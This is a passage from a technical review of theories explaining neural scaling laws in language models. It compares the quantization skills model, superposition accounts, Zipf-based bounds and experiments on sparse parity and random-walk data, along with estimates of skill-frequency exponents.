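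| Correlation exponent χ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted α_D | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured α_D, first five points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured α_D, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is close, especially for a formula with no constant fitted to the learning curves. On TinyStories, the measured exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect such a departure from the formula when the horizon approaches the length of the context window.

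They also tested the mechanism more directly by plotting, for each n, the loss on tokens with n tokens of context against D. These curves are widely separated, but the theory predicts that they coincide after multiplying the loss by n^η and dividing D by n^(2χ), and the curves did coincide on both datasets. For TinyStories, the match became visibly worse when χ was outside its measured range. The exception was a LLaMA-style model, whose curves matched best at a χ of about 0.65. That value would imply an α_D of 0.25, yet the model's overall learning curve was compatible with 0.185.

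Some evidence also supports the assumption that models quickly learn to use everything within the horizon. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its limit faster than D^(−0.185). If it had approached more slowly, that rate would have set the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this slower approach in shallow networks and kernel methods, which need far too much data to learn patterns across many tokens.

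It is less certain how far the result applies to large models. Nobody can count all contexts of ten or more tokens, so η is estimated from the losses of trained networks. The prediction therefore uses the loss at different context lengths to derive the loss at different dataset sizes. However, several architectures, including one that isn't a transformer, gave consistent entropy curves. For WikiText, the central estimate of η is based on three points, and χ describes the correlations only up to distances of about 32 tokens, beyond which they follow a different slope. The horizons in these experiments reached a few tens of tokens, while current models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more.

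The exponents are also slopes of the total loss, because Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both the entropy curve and the learning curve without subtracting the irreducible loss H_∞. The comparison is still fair, because the horizon argument links the two slopes with or without the constant. But a value of 0.14 or 0.19 can't be compared with the 0.37 in the refitted Chinchilla law, which applies to the reducible loss. The theory also has no formula for α_N or for width, so it is an alternative to the allocation accounts only for data scaling.

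### From Zipf's law to a limit on the exponents

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* also starts from text but derives limits on the exponents instead of exact values. It first derives Heaps' law, which describes how the number of different items in a text grows with the text's length t, from Zipf's law. If items occur independently with Zipf frequencies, this number grows as t^b with b = 1/s, like the number of features that Hutter's learner has stored.

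The second step uses an artificial source, the Santa Fe process. This is Hutter's toy model with item frequencies that follow Zipf's law and a permanent label for each item, set by a coin flip. The label gives a reader one bit of information when the item first appears and none after that. The information in a text of t tokens therefore has one part that grows in proportion to t and a second that grows as t^b. Hilberg's hypothesis is that real language has a part like the second.

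The last step no longer needs the Santa Fe process. Someone who has read t tokens can't predict the next one better than those t tokens permit. The growth of t^b per additional token is proportional to t^(−(1−b)), so the reducible loss can't fall faster than that. A model that can store only a limited amount of information faces a similar limit, because it can hold the t^b part only up to some length t. If parameters hold a fixed amount of information each, and with a further assumption about computation, the results are

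α_D ≤ 1 − b and α_N ≤ (1 − b)/b.

With b = 1/s, the right-hand sides are (s − 1)/s and s − 1, the exponents of the quantization model. They match because the derivation by Michaud and colleagues amounts to an analysis of the same Santa Fe process. The argument is therefore closer to a generalization of the skills account than to a rival. It replaces a list of skills with a statement about information, which one can try to measure.

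Measurements with a text-compression program give b ≈ 0.8 across many languages, which would limit α_D to 0.2 and α_N to 0.25. Kaplan's exponents are well below these limits. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.366 and 0.348, are well above them, as are those of Barkeshli and colleagues for web text. Either b is smaller than the compression program suggests (an α_D of 0.366 requires b to be at most 0.63), or the usual fits overestimate the exponents because they set the irreducible loss too high. The coupled fit of Videau and colleagues, which has a lower irreducible loss, gives 0.20 and 0.23, close to the limits.

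Cagnetta and colleagues' formula is compatible with this argument. Their assumption about H_n is a version of Hilberg's hypothesis with η = 1 − b, so the limit on α_D becomes η. They predict η/(2χ), where 2χ is about 1.8 in both datasets. The lower value makes sense because the limit describes an ideal reader who remembers the whole training text, while their models use only the tokens within the horizon.

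### Random walks on graphs

All these derivations assume a power law in the data and derive the scaling law from it. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether that assumption is necessary by training transformers on data without a power law.

They began with an Erdős–Rényi graph of 8,192 nodes and about 50,000 connections, in which every pair of nodes had the same chance of being connected. A typical node had 12 or 13 neighbours. A random walk moves from each node to one of its neighbours with equal probability, and the sequence of visited nodes serves as text, with one token per node. To predict the next token, a network has to learn which nodes are neighbours. Node frequencies in such a walk are nearly equal and correlations between tokens fall exponentially with distance, so neither follows a power law.

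Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers of various sizes on different amounts of this data, making one pass over each dataset and trying 14 learning rates. The loss still fell as a power law toward a constant, with average exponents of 1.03 for model size (α_N) and 0.75 for data (α_D). The best exponential fits had squared errors about seven times as large as those of the power-law fits for model size, and 24 times as large for data.

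They then repeated the experiment on other graphs and on increasingly realistic text. One dataset came from a bigram model, which chooses each token from the frequencies with which tokens follow the previous one in web text. Others came from small transformers trained on web text. The average exponents were:

| Training data | α_N | α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi graph, 1,000 nodes | 0.67 | 0.68 |
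| Erdős–Rényi graph, 8,192 nodes | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| The same size, with unequal step probabilities | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Erdős–Rényi graph, 50,000 nodes | 2.44 | 1.36 |
| Scale-free graph, 8,192 nodes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Bigram model of web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Barkeshli and colleagues emphasize that α_N falls steadily as the data become more like language. The runs in the table all use the same method to scale initial weights and learning rates with width, and in these runs α_N stops falling at the text from a two-layer transformer. The lower α_N of about 0.35 for web text comes from runs with the standard method and a longer context.

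A power law in the amount of data, D, was to be expected from ordinary sampling error, as in Bahri and colleagues' argument for a model with plenty of data. On the graph with 8,192 nodes, a program that counts how often each node follows each other node would have an excess loss of about 49,000/D nats, an exponent of exactly 1. The transformers learn more slowly than this program, with an exponent of 0.75.

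The power law in parameters is harder to explain. If the skills were equally common and each took the same number of parameters, the tail sum would fall linearly and reach zero once the network had room for all of them. Barkeshli and colleagues don't derive the curve they found. They compared the power law only with an exponential, and their fits were sensitive to the range of sizes included. The random-graph results also depended on a careful search over training settings. α_N rises from 0.67 to 2.44 as the graph grows, so it doesn't look like a stable property of this kind of data.

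Even so, the experiments undermine the premise that a power-law loss requires power-law frequencies. The quantization model and the theory of weak superposition both rely on this premise. In Brill's allocation problem, equally common features would each get an equal share of capacity, and the loss would fall as N^(−β), where β describes improvement on a single feature. Strong superposition also requires no particular frequencies. It predicts a loss proportional to 1/m, so α_N could be anywhere between 1/2 and 1 for these small models, because their embedding parameters grow with m and the rest with m². Most of the measured values fall in or near that range, but 2.44 is well outside it.

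The experiments do not contradict the premise that power-law frequencies can be enough to produce scaling laws. The derivations from Zipf frequencies remain valid, and the mechanism they describe may still operate in language. The scale-free graph does not test this mechanism, even though its node frequencies follow a power law and its scaling exponents hardly differ from those of the Erdős–Rényi graph of the same size. Its frequency exponent s is only about 0.5, and the tail sum gives a power law only for s above 1. Barkeshli and colleagues add that power laws might develop in a network's internal activity even when the data have none. In that case, a theory based on the frequencies of learned features could still hold, but it would have to explain where those frequencies come from.

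Their other suggestion is a stronger objection to deriving exponents from an optimal solution. They think that in many cases small models could represent a better solution than the one training finds. Choosing the best training method separately for each model size might then remove the power law in N altogether. If it did, the measured α_N would describe how model size helps training, and calculating the best use of limited capacity would give the right value only by accident.

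## Whether networks learn skills whole and in order of frequency

The quantization model assumes that a well-trained network has learned the most frequent skills completely and the rest not at all. Training could miss this optimum by leaving many skills half-learned or by learning some rare skills before common ones. Researchers can check for both directly in artificial tasks, where the skills are known, but in language models they have to infer the skills from the loss on individual tokens.

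### An artificial task with 500 skills

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on a task they call multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, each with its own fixed set of three task bits. The network must output 0 if the sum of those three bits is even and 1 if it is odd, and it has to learn from examples which three bits matter. If subtask 2 uses task bits 4, 17 and 60, for instance, and these are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is 0 whatever the other 97 task bits are.

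Subtask k appeared with a frequency proportional to k^(−s), with s set to 1.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units for 200,000 steps, using 20,000 new examples at each step. To vary the amount of data, they trained a wide network repeatedly on fixed datasets of 10,000 to 5 million examples and recorded its lowest loss on unseen examples.

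The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, data and training steps. On any single subtask, the loss stayed near its starting value and then dropped almost to zero, and it generally dropped first on frequent subtasks. The results were noisier when the number of parameters varied, perhaps because a network's random starting weights influence which subtasks it learns.

Parity is unusually favourable to sudden learning. A network that uses only two of the three relevant bits does no better than chance, because the third bit makes 0 and 1 equally likely. Partial knowledge of a subtask therefore does not lower the loss. In language it often does. When the next word is a French city, a model that spreads its probability over French cities has a lower loss than one that spreads it over all words. The experiment shows that the proposed mechanism can produce a scaling law, but only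 in a task designed to make skills nearly all-or-nothing.

### How long each skill takes

Even here, the measurements differ from the theory. The predicted exponent for training steps, α_S = (s − 1)/s, assumes that learning time is inversely proportional to a subtask's frequency, p. Michaud and colleagues counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that learning time was proportional to p^(−0.81) instead of p^(−1). A subtask 100 times rarer than another took about 42 times as long to learn. The measured α_S was about 0.45, while the predicted value was 0.29.

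The learning times explain only part of this gap. If they grow as p^(−0.81), the K-th subtask takes a time proportional to K^1.13, which raises the predicted exponent from 0.29 to 0.35. The rest may arise because the formula assumes infinitely many skills, whereas this tail sum ends at rank 500 and so shrinks faster. Its slope against K is about 0.48 at K = 10 and 0.66 at K = 50, instead of 0.40. Over that range, α_S would be between 0.43 and 0.58 with the measured learning times, and between 0.35 and 0.47 with times inversely proportional to frequency. Both ranges include 0.45, so the overall exponent is a poor test of the assumption about learning time. The direct comparison of time with frequency is much better evidence against it.

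When Michaud and colleagues varied s, α_S was consistently above the prediction, and α_D was well above it for small s. They suspect that α_D was too high because they measured the loss at its lowest point, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they included the subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/s), as the theory predicts. The parameter exponent α_N was below s − 1 for small s and above it for large s. A short list of subtasks can't explain the low values, because it would raise every exponent. They suggest that a network's size affects both how well training works and how much the network can hold.

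Sudden drops don't require anything discrete in the training process. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws in the multitask sparse parity problem* (2024), Nam, Fonseca and colleagues treat the jumps and the power laws of this task within one set of solvable equations. A simple case shows how a jump can arise. Suppose the strength r of a skill is the product of two parameters, such as weights in successive layers, and the skill contributes p(1 − r)²/2 to the loss. If both parameters start out small and equal, gradient descent gives

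dr/dt = 2 p r (1 − r).

Progress is slow at first because the gradient for each parameter is proportional to the other parameter, which is still small. Starting from r = 0.001, the skill reaches 10% of its full strength at time 2.4/p and 90% at 4.6/p. With a single parameter instead of a product, it would reach 10% at 0.1/p and 90% at 2.3/p. Reaching 90% takes about twice as long as reaching 10% with the product, but 22 times as long with the single parameter, so on a logarithmic time axis the first curve looks like a jump and the second looks gradual.

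In both versions, learning time is proportional to 1/p and average loss falls with exponent (s − 1)/s. The exponent depends on how learning time varies with frequency, so a scaling exponent of this form is not evidence that a network learns its skills whole.

### Skills that compete for updates

Rare skills may take less time to learn than their frequency suggests. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity subtasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare subtask took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times as long as they had expected. The network made little progress on it until it had finished learning the common one, and then improved quickly. They call this the Domino effect.

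Their explanation involves the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so a skill with a tenth of the gradient improves a tenth as fast. Adam, the optimizer in this experiment, also accounts for the size of each parameter's recent gradients. SignGD, an extreme case of Adam, uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every parameter by the same fixed amount.

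Suppose a common skill has the gradient (10, −10, 10, −10) on four parameters and a rare skill has (1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is (11, −9, 9, −11), which has the same signs as the common skill's gradient, so SignGD takes the same step it would take without the rare skill. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill's gradient vanishes and the rare skill determines all four signs. The steps are as large as before, so the network learns the rare skill just as fast.

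In simulations with two skills and no neural network, as one skill became rarer, its learning time under SignGD levelled off at twice that of the common skill. Under plain gradient descent, its learning time grew roughly in inverse proportion to its frequency, and the result for Adam was in between.

*Physics of Skill Learning* summarizes this competition in what it calls the Resource model. If u_k is the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn, starting at 1, then

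rate at which u_k falls = η × p_k u_k / (p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + … + w).

Here η sets the overall speed, and w stands for movement that noise wastes. If w is zero, the rates for all skills add up to η, so the total amount learned grows steadily whatever the frequencies are. When each skill is much rarer than the one before it, the network learns them strictly in turn and spends the same time on each. This limit is the Domino model. Learning K skills takes a time proportional to K, which gives

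α_S = s − 1,

the same as α_N. In the quantization model α_S is always smaller than α_N.

Power-law frequencies are much closer together, however. The equations imply that u_k^(1/p_k) is the same for all skills at any moment. At s = 1.4, when a network has learned half of skill 100, it has already learned 84% of skill 50 and 23% of skill 200. The network still learns skills in order of frequency, but it is partway through many of them at once. This does not change the exponent, because the range of partly learned skills is proportional to K.

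Waste does change it. The solution of the Resource model implies that reaching rank K takes a time of roughly

(c K + w/p_K) / η,

where c is a constant, about 3 for s = 1.4. While the first term dominates, the exponent is s − 1. The second term grows as K^s and eventually takes over, which brings back the quantization model's (s − 1)/s. With w = 0.1 and s = 1.4, the two terms are equal at around rank 300. The exponent should therefore lie between the two formulas and drift downwards during training. In the simulations, smaller learning rates reduced w, while noisier gradients and smaller batches increased it.

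Liu, Liu and their coauthors then trained networks on multitask sparse parity with four settings of Adam. For the best-performing settings, α_S and α_N tended to lie between (s − 1)/s and s − 1. That fits a mixture of the two mechanisms, though the earlier caution about the 500-item list applies here too. α_N also depended on the optimizer, which is harder to reconcile with the argument from optimal allocation, because changing Adam's settings would not affect the exponent if capacity alone determined how many skills a network learned.

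The corrected Chinchilla fit has nearly equal exponents for parameters and data. Those models mostly trained on fresh text, so more data meant more steps, and equal exponents for parameters and steps would agree with the fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* points out this agreement without claiming that the Domino model fully describes language models. It also reports a simulation with more skills than parameters, in which the skills' directions overlap. At s = 1, where counting skills gives an exponent of zero, the simulated α_N was 0.34, close to the Chinchilla value. But the match may be weak evidence about language, because the simulation had only 1,000 skills. With that few, the plain tail sum at s = 1 already has a slope of 1/ln(1,000/K), which is 0.33 at K = 50.

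### Tokens that improve at one size or at several

To look for skills in real language models, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters on about 10 million individual tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and their share grew with model size, but most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of about 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). The losses did not form two clusters, one for tokens whose skill the model had learned and one for the rest, as they would if every token relied on one skill and every skill lowered the loss by the same amount.

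The loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size and changed little at others, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues describe the two cases with terms from genetics, calling a token monogenic if it depends on one skill and polygenic if it depends on many. Predicting a name in a news story, for example, might draw on grammar, the topic, earlier mentions of the person and knowledge of who holds which office. If models acquire these skills at different sizes, the loss falls in several steps.

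The scaling law can still be derived if this reply is right. If learning a relevant skill multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor, it reduces the loss by the same amount regardless of what else the model has learned. The average reducible loss is still a sum over unlearned skills, each weighted by the fraction of tokens that use it. These fractions no longer add up to 1, since a token can use several skills, but the tail sum has the same exponent.

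If a single token can draw on many skills, the theory becomes as hard to test on single tokens as on whole tasks. A token that draws on 20 skills of very different frequencies has a loss curve with 20 small steps, which looks smooth. Michaud and colleagues said in 2023 that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They added that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation. In an essay of January 2026, Michaud worried that such additions to the theory were "epicycles", after the extra circles that kept the Earth-centred model of the heavens in line with observations.

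Sharp drops are ambiguous too. The measurements used one training run for each model size, so a drop between two sizes might be due to luck in one of the runs. The seven models also span a factor of more than 300 in size, so each is on average 2.6 times as large as the one before, and a gradual improvement within such a gap looks like a jump.

Measuring loss on groups of related tokens is less noisy than measuring it on single tokens, and can reveal changes that the overall average hides. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports that Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026) used such groups to find breakthroughs during language model training that the average loss obscured. Such results make it more plausible that a smooth average contains many abrupt changes. They don't establish that each change is one complete skill, because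 a sudden improvement on a group of examples could also come from several partial skills being learned at the same time, as Minniti and colleagues note.

### Progress before the loss falls

A model can also learn while its loss stays flat. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten standard problems, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. For each amount of compute, they searched over model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates, and kept the run with the lowest loss. On six of the ten tasks, this lowest loss changed little over a wide range of compute and then fell steeply.

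Naidu and colleagues then looked inside the networks for the intermediate results of textbook algorithms. When adding numbers, for example, one such result is the carry, the 1 that moves into the next column when a column overflows. For each of these features, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions, to read it from the network's internal activity. Some features, including the carry for the first few digits, became readable while the loss was still almost flat. They call these quiet features.

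To check that the networks used these features, the researchers measured the loss after removing the direction a probe had found for each one. In 16-bit addition, removing the carry raised the loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. Removing a feature that gives the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition but raised the loss to 0.79 in 32-bit addition. The networks tested on addition had already mastered the task, with losses close to zero before removal, so these tests don't show that the features did anything useful while the loss was flat. In the runs with the most computing power, many quiet features became harder to read again, perhaps because the networks had found other representations.

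Quiet features make it unclear what counts as a skill in the quantization model. If addition is one skill, a network can learn parts of it long before the loss falls, and these parts presumably take up capacity that the theory treats as free. If the carry is itself a skill, the network learned it before the carry reduced the loss, although the theory ranks skills by how much they reduce the loss.

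### Skills that depend on other skills

Frequency can't fully determine the order in which skills are learned if some skills build on others. Michaud and colleagues treated skills as independent but suggested that a network of dependencies might be more realistic. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark followed this up in 2025 with *On the creation of narrow AI*. According to Minniti and colleagues' summary, that paper found that broad training can supply the prerequisites for a narrow skill. A model may then learn a skill that is rare in the data early, because it has already learned most of the prerequisites.

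Minniti and colleagues turn this into a rule for learning time:

learning time ∝ κ / p,

where p is the fraction of examples that need the skill and κ is its conditional complexity, the difficulty of learning it given what the network already knows. Computing x⁸ from scratch is hard, for instance, but easy for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. The quantization model's rule is the special case in which κ is the same for every skill.

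The test used a version of sparse parity in which some subtasks can build on others. When 64 subtasks were independent and equally complex, networks tended to learn the more frequent ones earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. The average loss took about 23 times as long to fall as the loss on a typical subtask. This reproduces the pattern in which sudden drops on individual subtasks average into a smooth curve, though the correlation leaves some room for exceptions to the frequency order.

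In another version, each subtask combined its own parity with a second parity shared with other subtasks. The answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned neither parity can do no better than assign the answer 1 a probability of 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. Once it has learned the subtask's own parity, it can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0. In the other half of cases, both answers are equally likely and the loss is 1 bit, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. The loss on one such subtask paused near 0.5 bits before falling to zero. This is the staircase that a polygenic token should have, and the experimenters can calculate the height of the step here because they know the skills involved.

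Changing the frequency of subtasks could also reverse the order in which networks learned them. Networks learned the simpler subtasks first when the combined subtasks that built on them were only 1.1 times as frequent, but learned most of the combined subtasks first when those were five times as frequent, apparently learning them directly instead of building on the simpler ones. The same set of target functions can thus lead to different skills, depending on the data, so a fixed list of skills that every network learns in the same order is at best an approximation.

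The scaling law can still hold when skills depend on one another. Minniti and colleagues argue that general skills near the root of such a hierarchy are few and frequent, while specialized ones are numerous and rare. If the number of skills grows with depth at the right rate relative to how fast their frequency falls, the frequencies again follow a power law in rank k. In networks of ten widths trained on a hierarchy built this way, the fitted parameter exponents were within 6% of s − 1. The data exponents differed from (s − 1)/s by 10% to 27%, depending on which part of the curve was fitted. If rarer skills also need more examples each, as k^δ, the data exponent falls to (s − 1)/(s + δ), so the exponent can change even when the order of learning does not.

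They also looked for skills in a small transformer trained on 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They measured how much each stretch of training lowered the loss on each prediction, and split these measurements into 13 components. Three components lowered the loss almost entirely in the first saved interval, and the others were active at distinct times between roughly steps 250 and 1,500. In a finer split into 22 components, later ones tended to be less frequent. The method forces each prediction to belong fully to a component or not at all, but it doesn't force components to appear suddenly, so their timing is evidence of how the network learned. However, number names follow a short set of rules, and Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on ordinary text.

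### When superposition removes the order

All these accounts keep some version of learning in sequence. Superposition may remove it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a "student" network to reproduce 1,024 features, each multiplied by a fixed importance. The features had frequencies proportional to k^(−s) and importances proportional to k^(−b). In the version without superposition, every feature has its own parameter, which approaches its target exponentially at a rate proportional to the feature's frequency. The loss then falls with time as a power law whose exponent is

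(s + 2b − 1) / s.

With equal importances (b = 0) this is (s − 1)/s, as in the quantization model, even though the student learns each feature gradually.

In the other version, the student compresses the features along fixed random directions into 128, 256 or 512 dimensions. A trainable square matrix processes the compressed signal, and the student then reads the features back along the same directions, with a bias and a ReLU to suppress interference. During the middle of training, the exponent was close to 1 for every tested combination of s and b. The losses on common and rare features fell together. After 1,000 units of training time, the student without superposition had learned about 400 features and hardly started on the rest, whereas the compressed student had made progress on all 1,024.

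The three accounts give very different exponents for training steps:

| Account | Formula for α_S | s = 1.1 | s = 1.4 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization model, or no superposition with b = 0 | (s − 1)/s | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Domino model | s − 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Superposition | about 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas in the first two rows assume infinitely many features. Chen and colleagues compare their exponent of 1 with 0.09 at s = 1.1 and report a more than tenfold acceleration. But summing their formula over 1,024 features gives a slope of about 0.3 once the student has learned about the first 30 features. By that comparison, superposition makes the exponent about three times larger.

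Features are learned in parallel because each parameter in the shared matrix affects many of them. An update that improves the output for a common feature also changes the output for rare ones. In a simplified linear version, Chen and colleagues show that with random directions, all parts of the matrix are learned at nearly the same rate. This explains why the features improve together but not why the loss falls as 1/t. That exponent appears only with the ReLU and the bias, and Chen and colleagues don't explain where it comes from. Students that could also train their directions had exponents between 0.99 and 1.08, so the exponent doesn't depend on keeping the directions fixed.

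Part of the effect may come from the task. With b = 0 the student has to copy every feature, so a matrix that works for common features also works for rare ones. A larger b changes only how strongly the student should reproduce each feature. In language, knowing one fact or rule often doesn't help with another, so the updates for common skills might do little for rare ones, or even interfere with them. Repeating the experiment with features that need unrelated outputs would show how far the result extends.

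The acceleration is also temporary, because the compressed student has too few dimensions and its loss eventually stops falling. At s = 1.1 with equal importances, this final loss fell with width as m^(−1.30), somewhat faster than the 1/m that Liu, Liu and Gore found for many frequency distributions. A network in superposition could therefore have one exponent for training time and another for width, neither of which gives s directly.

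### Experiments that could decide

Michaud and colleagues propose training several models of each size from different random starting points, to see whether the average loss on an apparently monogenic token falls smoothly. The spread between runs would be more informative than the average, which can be smooth even if every run learns the skill suddenly, as long as the jumps happen at slightly different model sizes. With sudden learning, some runs close to the critical size would have a high loss on the token and others a low one, with few in between. Gradual learning would produce a single cluster of losses that shifts as models grow. The best tokens for this test are those with the sharpest drops in loss, since the theory is already consistent with smooth curves for the others.

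The order of learning is easier to observe during training than across model sizes, because one run provides many checkpoints. Michaud and colleagues evaluated the four smallest Pythia models at 143 checkpoints each, but reported only average losses and the distribution of losses over time. Grouping tokens by the skill that predicting them seems to require would allow a direct comparison of when networks learn each skill. If networks learn skills in sequence, the loss on tokens that depend on rare skills should stay flat until the network has learned the common ones. If superposition makes networks learn skills in parallel, the loss on all groups should start to fall at about the same time.

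Both tests would be clearer if researchers added artificial skills, such as invented facts or small codes, to the training data at chosen frequencies. They could then check whether the time to learn a skill of frequency p grows as 1/p, as the quantization model assumes, or more slowly, as it did for sparse parity. Repeating the runs with plain gradient descent and with Adam would show whether the optimizer accounts for the difference. Researchers could also give some skills a prerequisite, but not others of the same frequency, to measure how much the order of learning depends on what the network has already learned.

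## Whether feature frequencies in language follow the required power law

In the quantization model, the size exponent depends only on how quickly skill frequencies fall with rank, so each measured α_N requires a particular s. The interference account allows a wider range of s. Under strong superposition, the toy networks of Liu and colleagues had a width exponent near 1 unless s was above about 1.5. A good measurement of s could therefore refute the quantization model, but it would count against the interference account only if it showed that feature frequencies in language are very unequal.

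### The value of s that each fit requires

The quantization model gives s = 1 + α_N for model size and s = 1/(1 − α_D) for data. Applied to the published fits, these formulas give quite different targets:

| Loss fit | s from α_N | s from α_D |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, no constant | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Pythia, no constant | 1.08 | – |
| Pythia, with a constant | about 1.16 | – |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled form | 1.23 | 1.25 |
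| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, web text | 1.37 | 2.01 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 1.49 | 1.42 |

Michaud and colleagues looked for a value of 1.08 in language, but that value comes from a fit without a constant. The Chinchilla refit includes a constant and gives 1.35, which is the fairer target for ordinary text if that constant is right.

These two values describe fairly similar frequency curves. The 10,000th skill is 147 times rarer than the 100th with s = 1.083 and 501 times rarer with s = 1.35, so a method that misjudges the frequency of rare skills by a factor of three or four can't distinguish between them.

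If α_N is 0.35, weak superposition would need a steeper curve, with s around 1.7, while Brill's theory of unequal shares is consistent with any s of at least 1.35.

### Token frequencies

Tokens are the easiest candidate features to count. Liu and colleagues ran the tokenizers of four model families (Pythia, OPT, Qwen2.5 and GPT-2) on four text collections, counting a million tokens for each of the 16 combinations. They fitted a straight line to log frequency against log rank, using points evenly spaced in log rank. The exponent was close to 1 every time. The frequencies of rare tokens are uncertain, because with an exponent of 1, a token at rank 50,000 would appear only about twice in a million.

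For words, the exponent s is also near 1. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) takes it to be exactly 1 and treats any departure as a small correction, which is reasonable in a study of vocabulary. In the skills account, though, that correction, s − 1, is the scaling exponent. Halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times as many parameters if s were 1.10, and about a million times as many if s were 1.05.

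At s = 1 the tail-sum formula gives no usable exponent, because the tail sum is logarithmic and its slope depends on the rank K at which the tail begins. For a vocabulary of 50,257, the slope is 0.16 at K = 100, 0.26 at K = 1,000 and 0.62 at K = 10,000. It reaches 0.35, the Chinchilla value, near K = 2,900. A power law fitted around that rank could therefore match Chinchilla, but the match would be an artifact of the range chosen.

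Tokens are probably the wrong unit for the skills account. A language model of any size assigns some probability to every token in its vocabulary, but a small model lacks knowledge of when each token comes next. That knowledge doesn't divide neatly by token. Predicting "the" may draw on hundreds of regularities, and a single skill, such as continuing a numbered list, can be used to predict many tokens.

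A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a token of frequency p is divided evenly among a number of skills proportional to p^a, so that common tokens involve more skills than rare ones. If token frequencies fall as rank to the power −t, the skills follow a power law too, with

s − 1 = (t − 1) / (1 − a t),

as long as a t is below 1. If t is exactly 1, then s is also 1, whatever the value of a. But a small excess over 1 can grow a good deal. With t = 1.05 and a = 0.8, s is 1.31. The most common token would then involve about 2,300 times as many skills as the 10,000th, which may not be absurd for a word like "the". Real tokens won't split this evenly, but the example shows that token counts near 1 do not rule out skills with an s of 1.3 or more.

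Tokens are a more natural unit for the interference account, because a language model's last layer has one direction for each token. The exact exponent of the frequency distribution also matters less here. Liu and colleagues only needed to check that token frequencies don't fall so steeply that their width exponent moves away from 1. That happens when the frequency exponent passes 1.5, and a value around 1 is well below that.

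### Clusters of gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried to count skills directly. They reasoned that if a network uses the same internal mechanism to predict two tokens, the gradients of the loss on those tokens should point in similar directions. Grouping tokens by gradient would then group them by skill, and the size of each group would show how often the network uses that skill.

The method takes a lot of compute, so they applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens to which the model assigned a probability above about 90%, because the method can only find skills that the model has learned. They left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a phrase from earlier in the text, because these tokens were very common and clustered badly. For each remaining token, they computed the gradient, scaled it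 to length 1 and measured its angle to all the others. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to sort the tokens into a preset number of groups.

Many of the groups made sense. In most groups, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognizable reason. One group instead contained different tokens that each continued a numerical sequence. Other groups showed no coherent pattern.

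The method doesn't fix the number of groups, so Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with many group counts, plotted group size against rank for each, and fitted a line to the outer edge of all the curves. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the slope gave s = 1.24, compared with the 1.08 they had expected. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

That uncertainty came from simulations that generated artificial gradients for up to 1,000 skills with known frequencies, added noise and clustered them in the same way. The estimated exponent rose with the true one but missed it by around 0.2. Adding a large amount of noise in a high-dimensional space also reproduced the sag and sudden drop seen in the language model's curves. The bends in the real curves may therefore come from the method, but the same noise would make it hard to tell whether the underlying frequencies follow a power law.

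In a second, more worrying control, Michaud and colleagues clustered 10,000 examples from a network trained on multitask sparse parity, where they had set s to 1.4. The clusters gave an estimate of about 1.1, even though conditions were better than they would be for language, since every example belonged to exactly one subtask and the network had mastered all the examples used. Clustering may have split large groups and merged small ones, which would flatten the curve.

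The language estimate of 1.24 has an uncertainty of 0.2, so its range of 1.04 to 1.44 includes both 1.08 and 1.35. Correcting for the error in the parity control would move the estimate closer to 1.5, but this correction is little better than a guess because the control used a different kind of network on a different task. The measurement makes some possibilities unlikely, such as an s of 2 or skills that are all equally common, but it can't show which loss fit is right. It also can't distinguish between skills and interference, because the range lies below 1.5, where the interference account predicts the same width exponent for every s.

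Clustering more tokens would help, because the groups are tiny. Even if the 10,000 tokens involved only 1,000 skills, with s = 1.083, the hundredth most common skill would account for about twelve tokens and the thousandth for about one.

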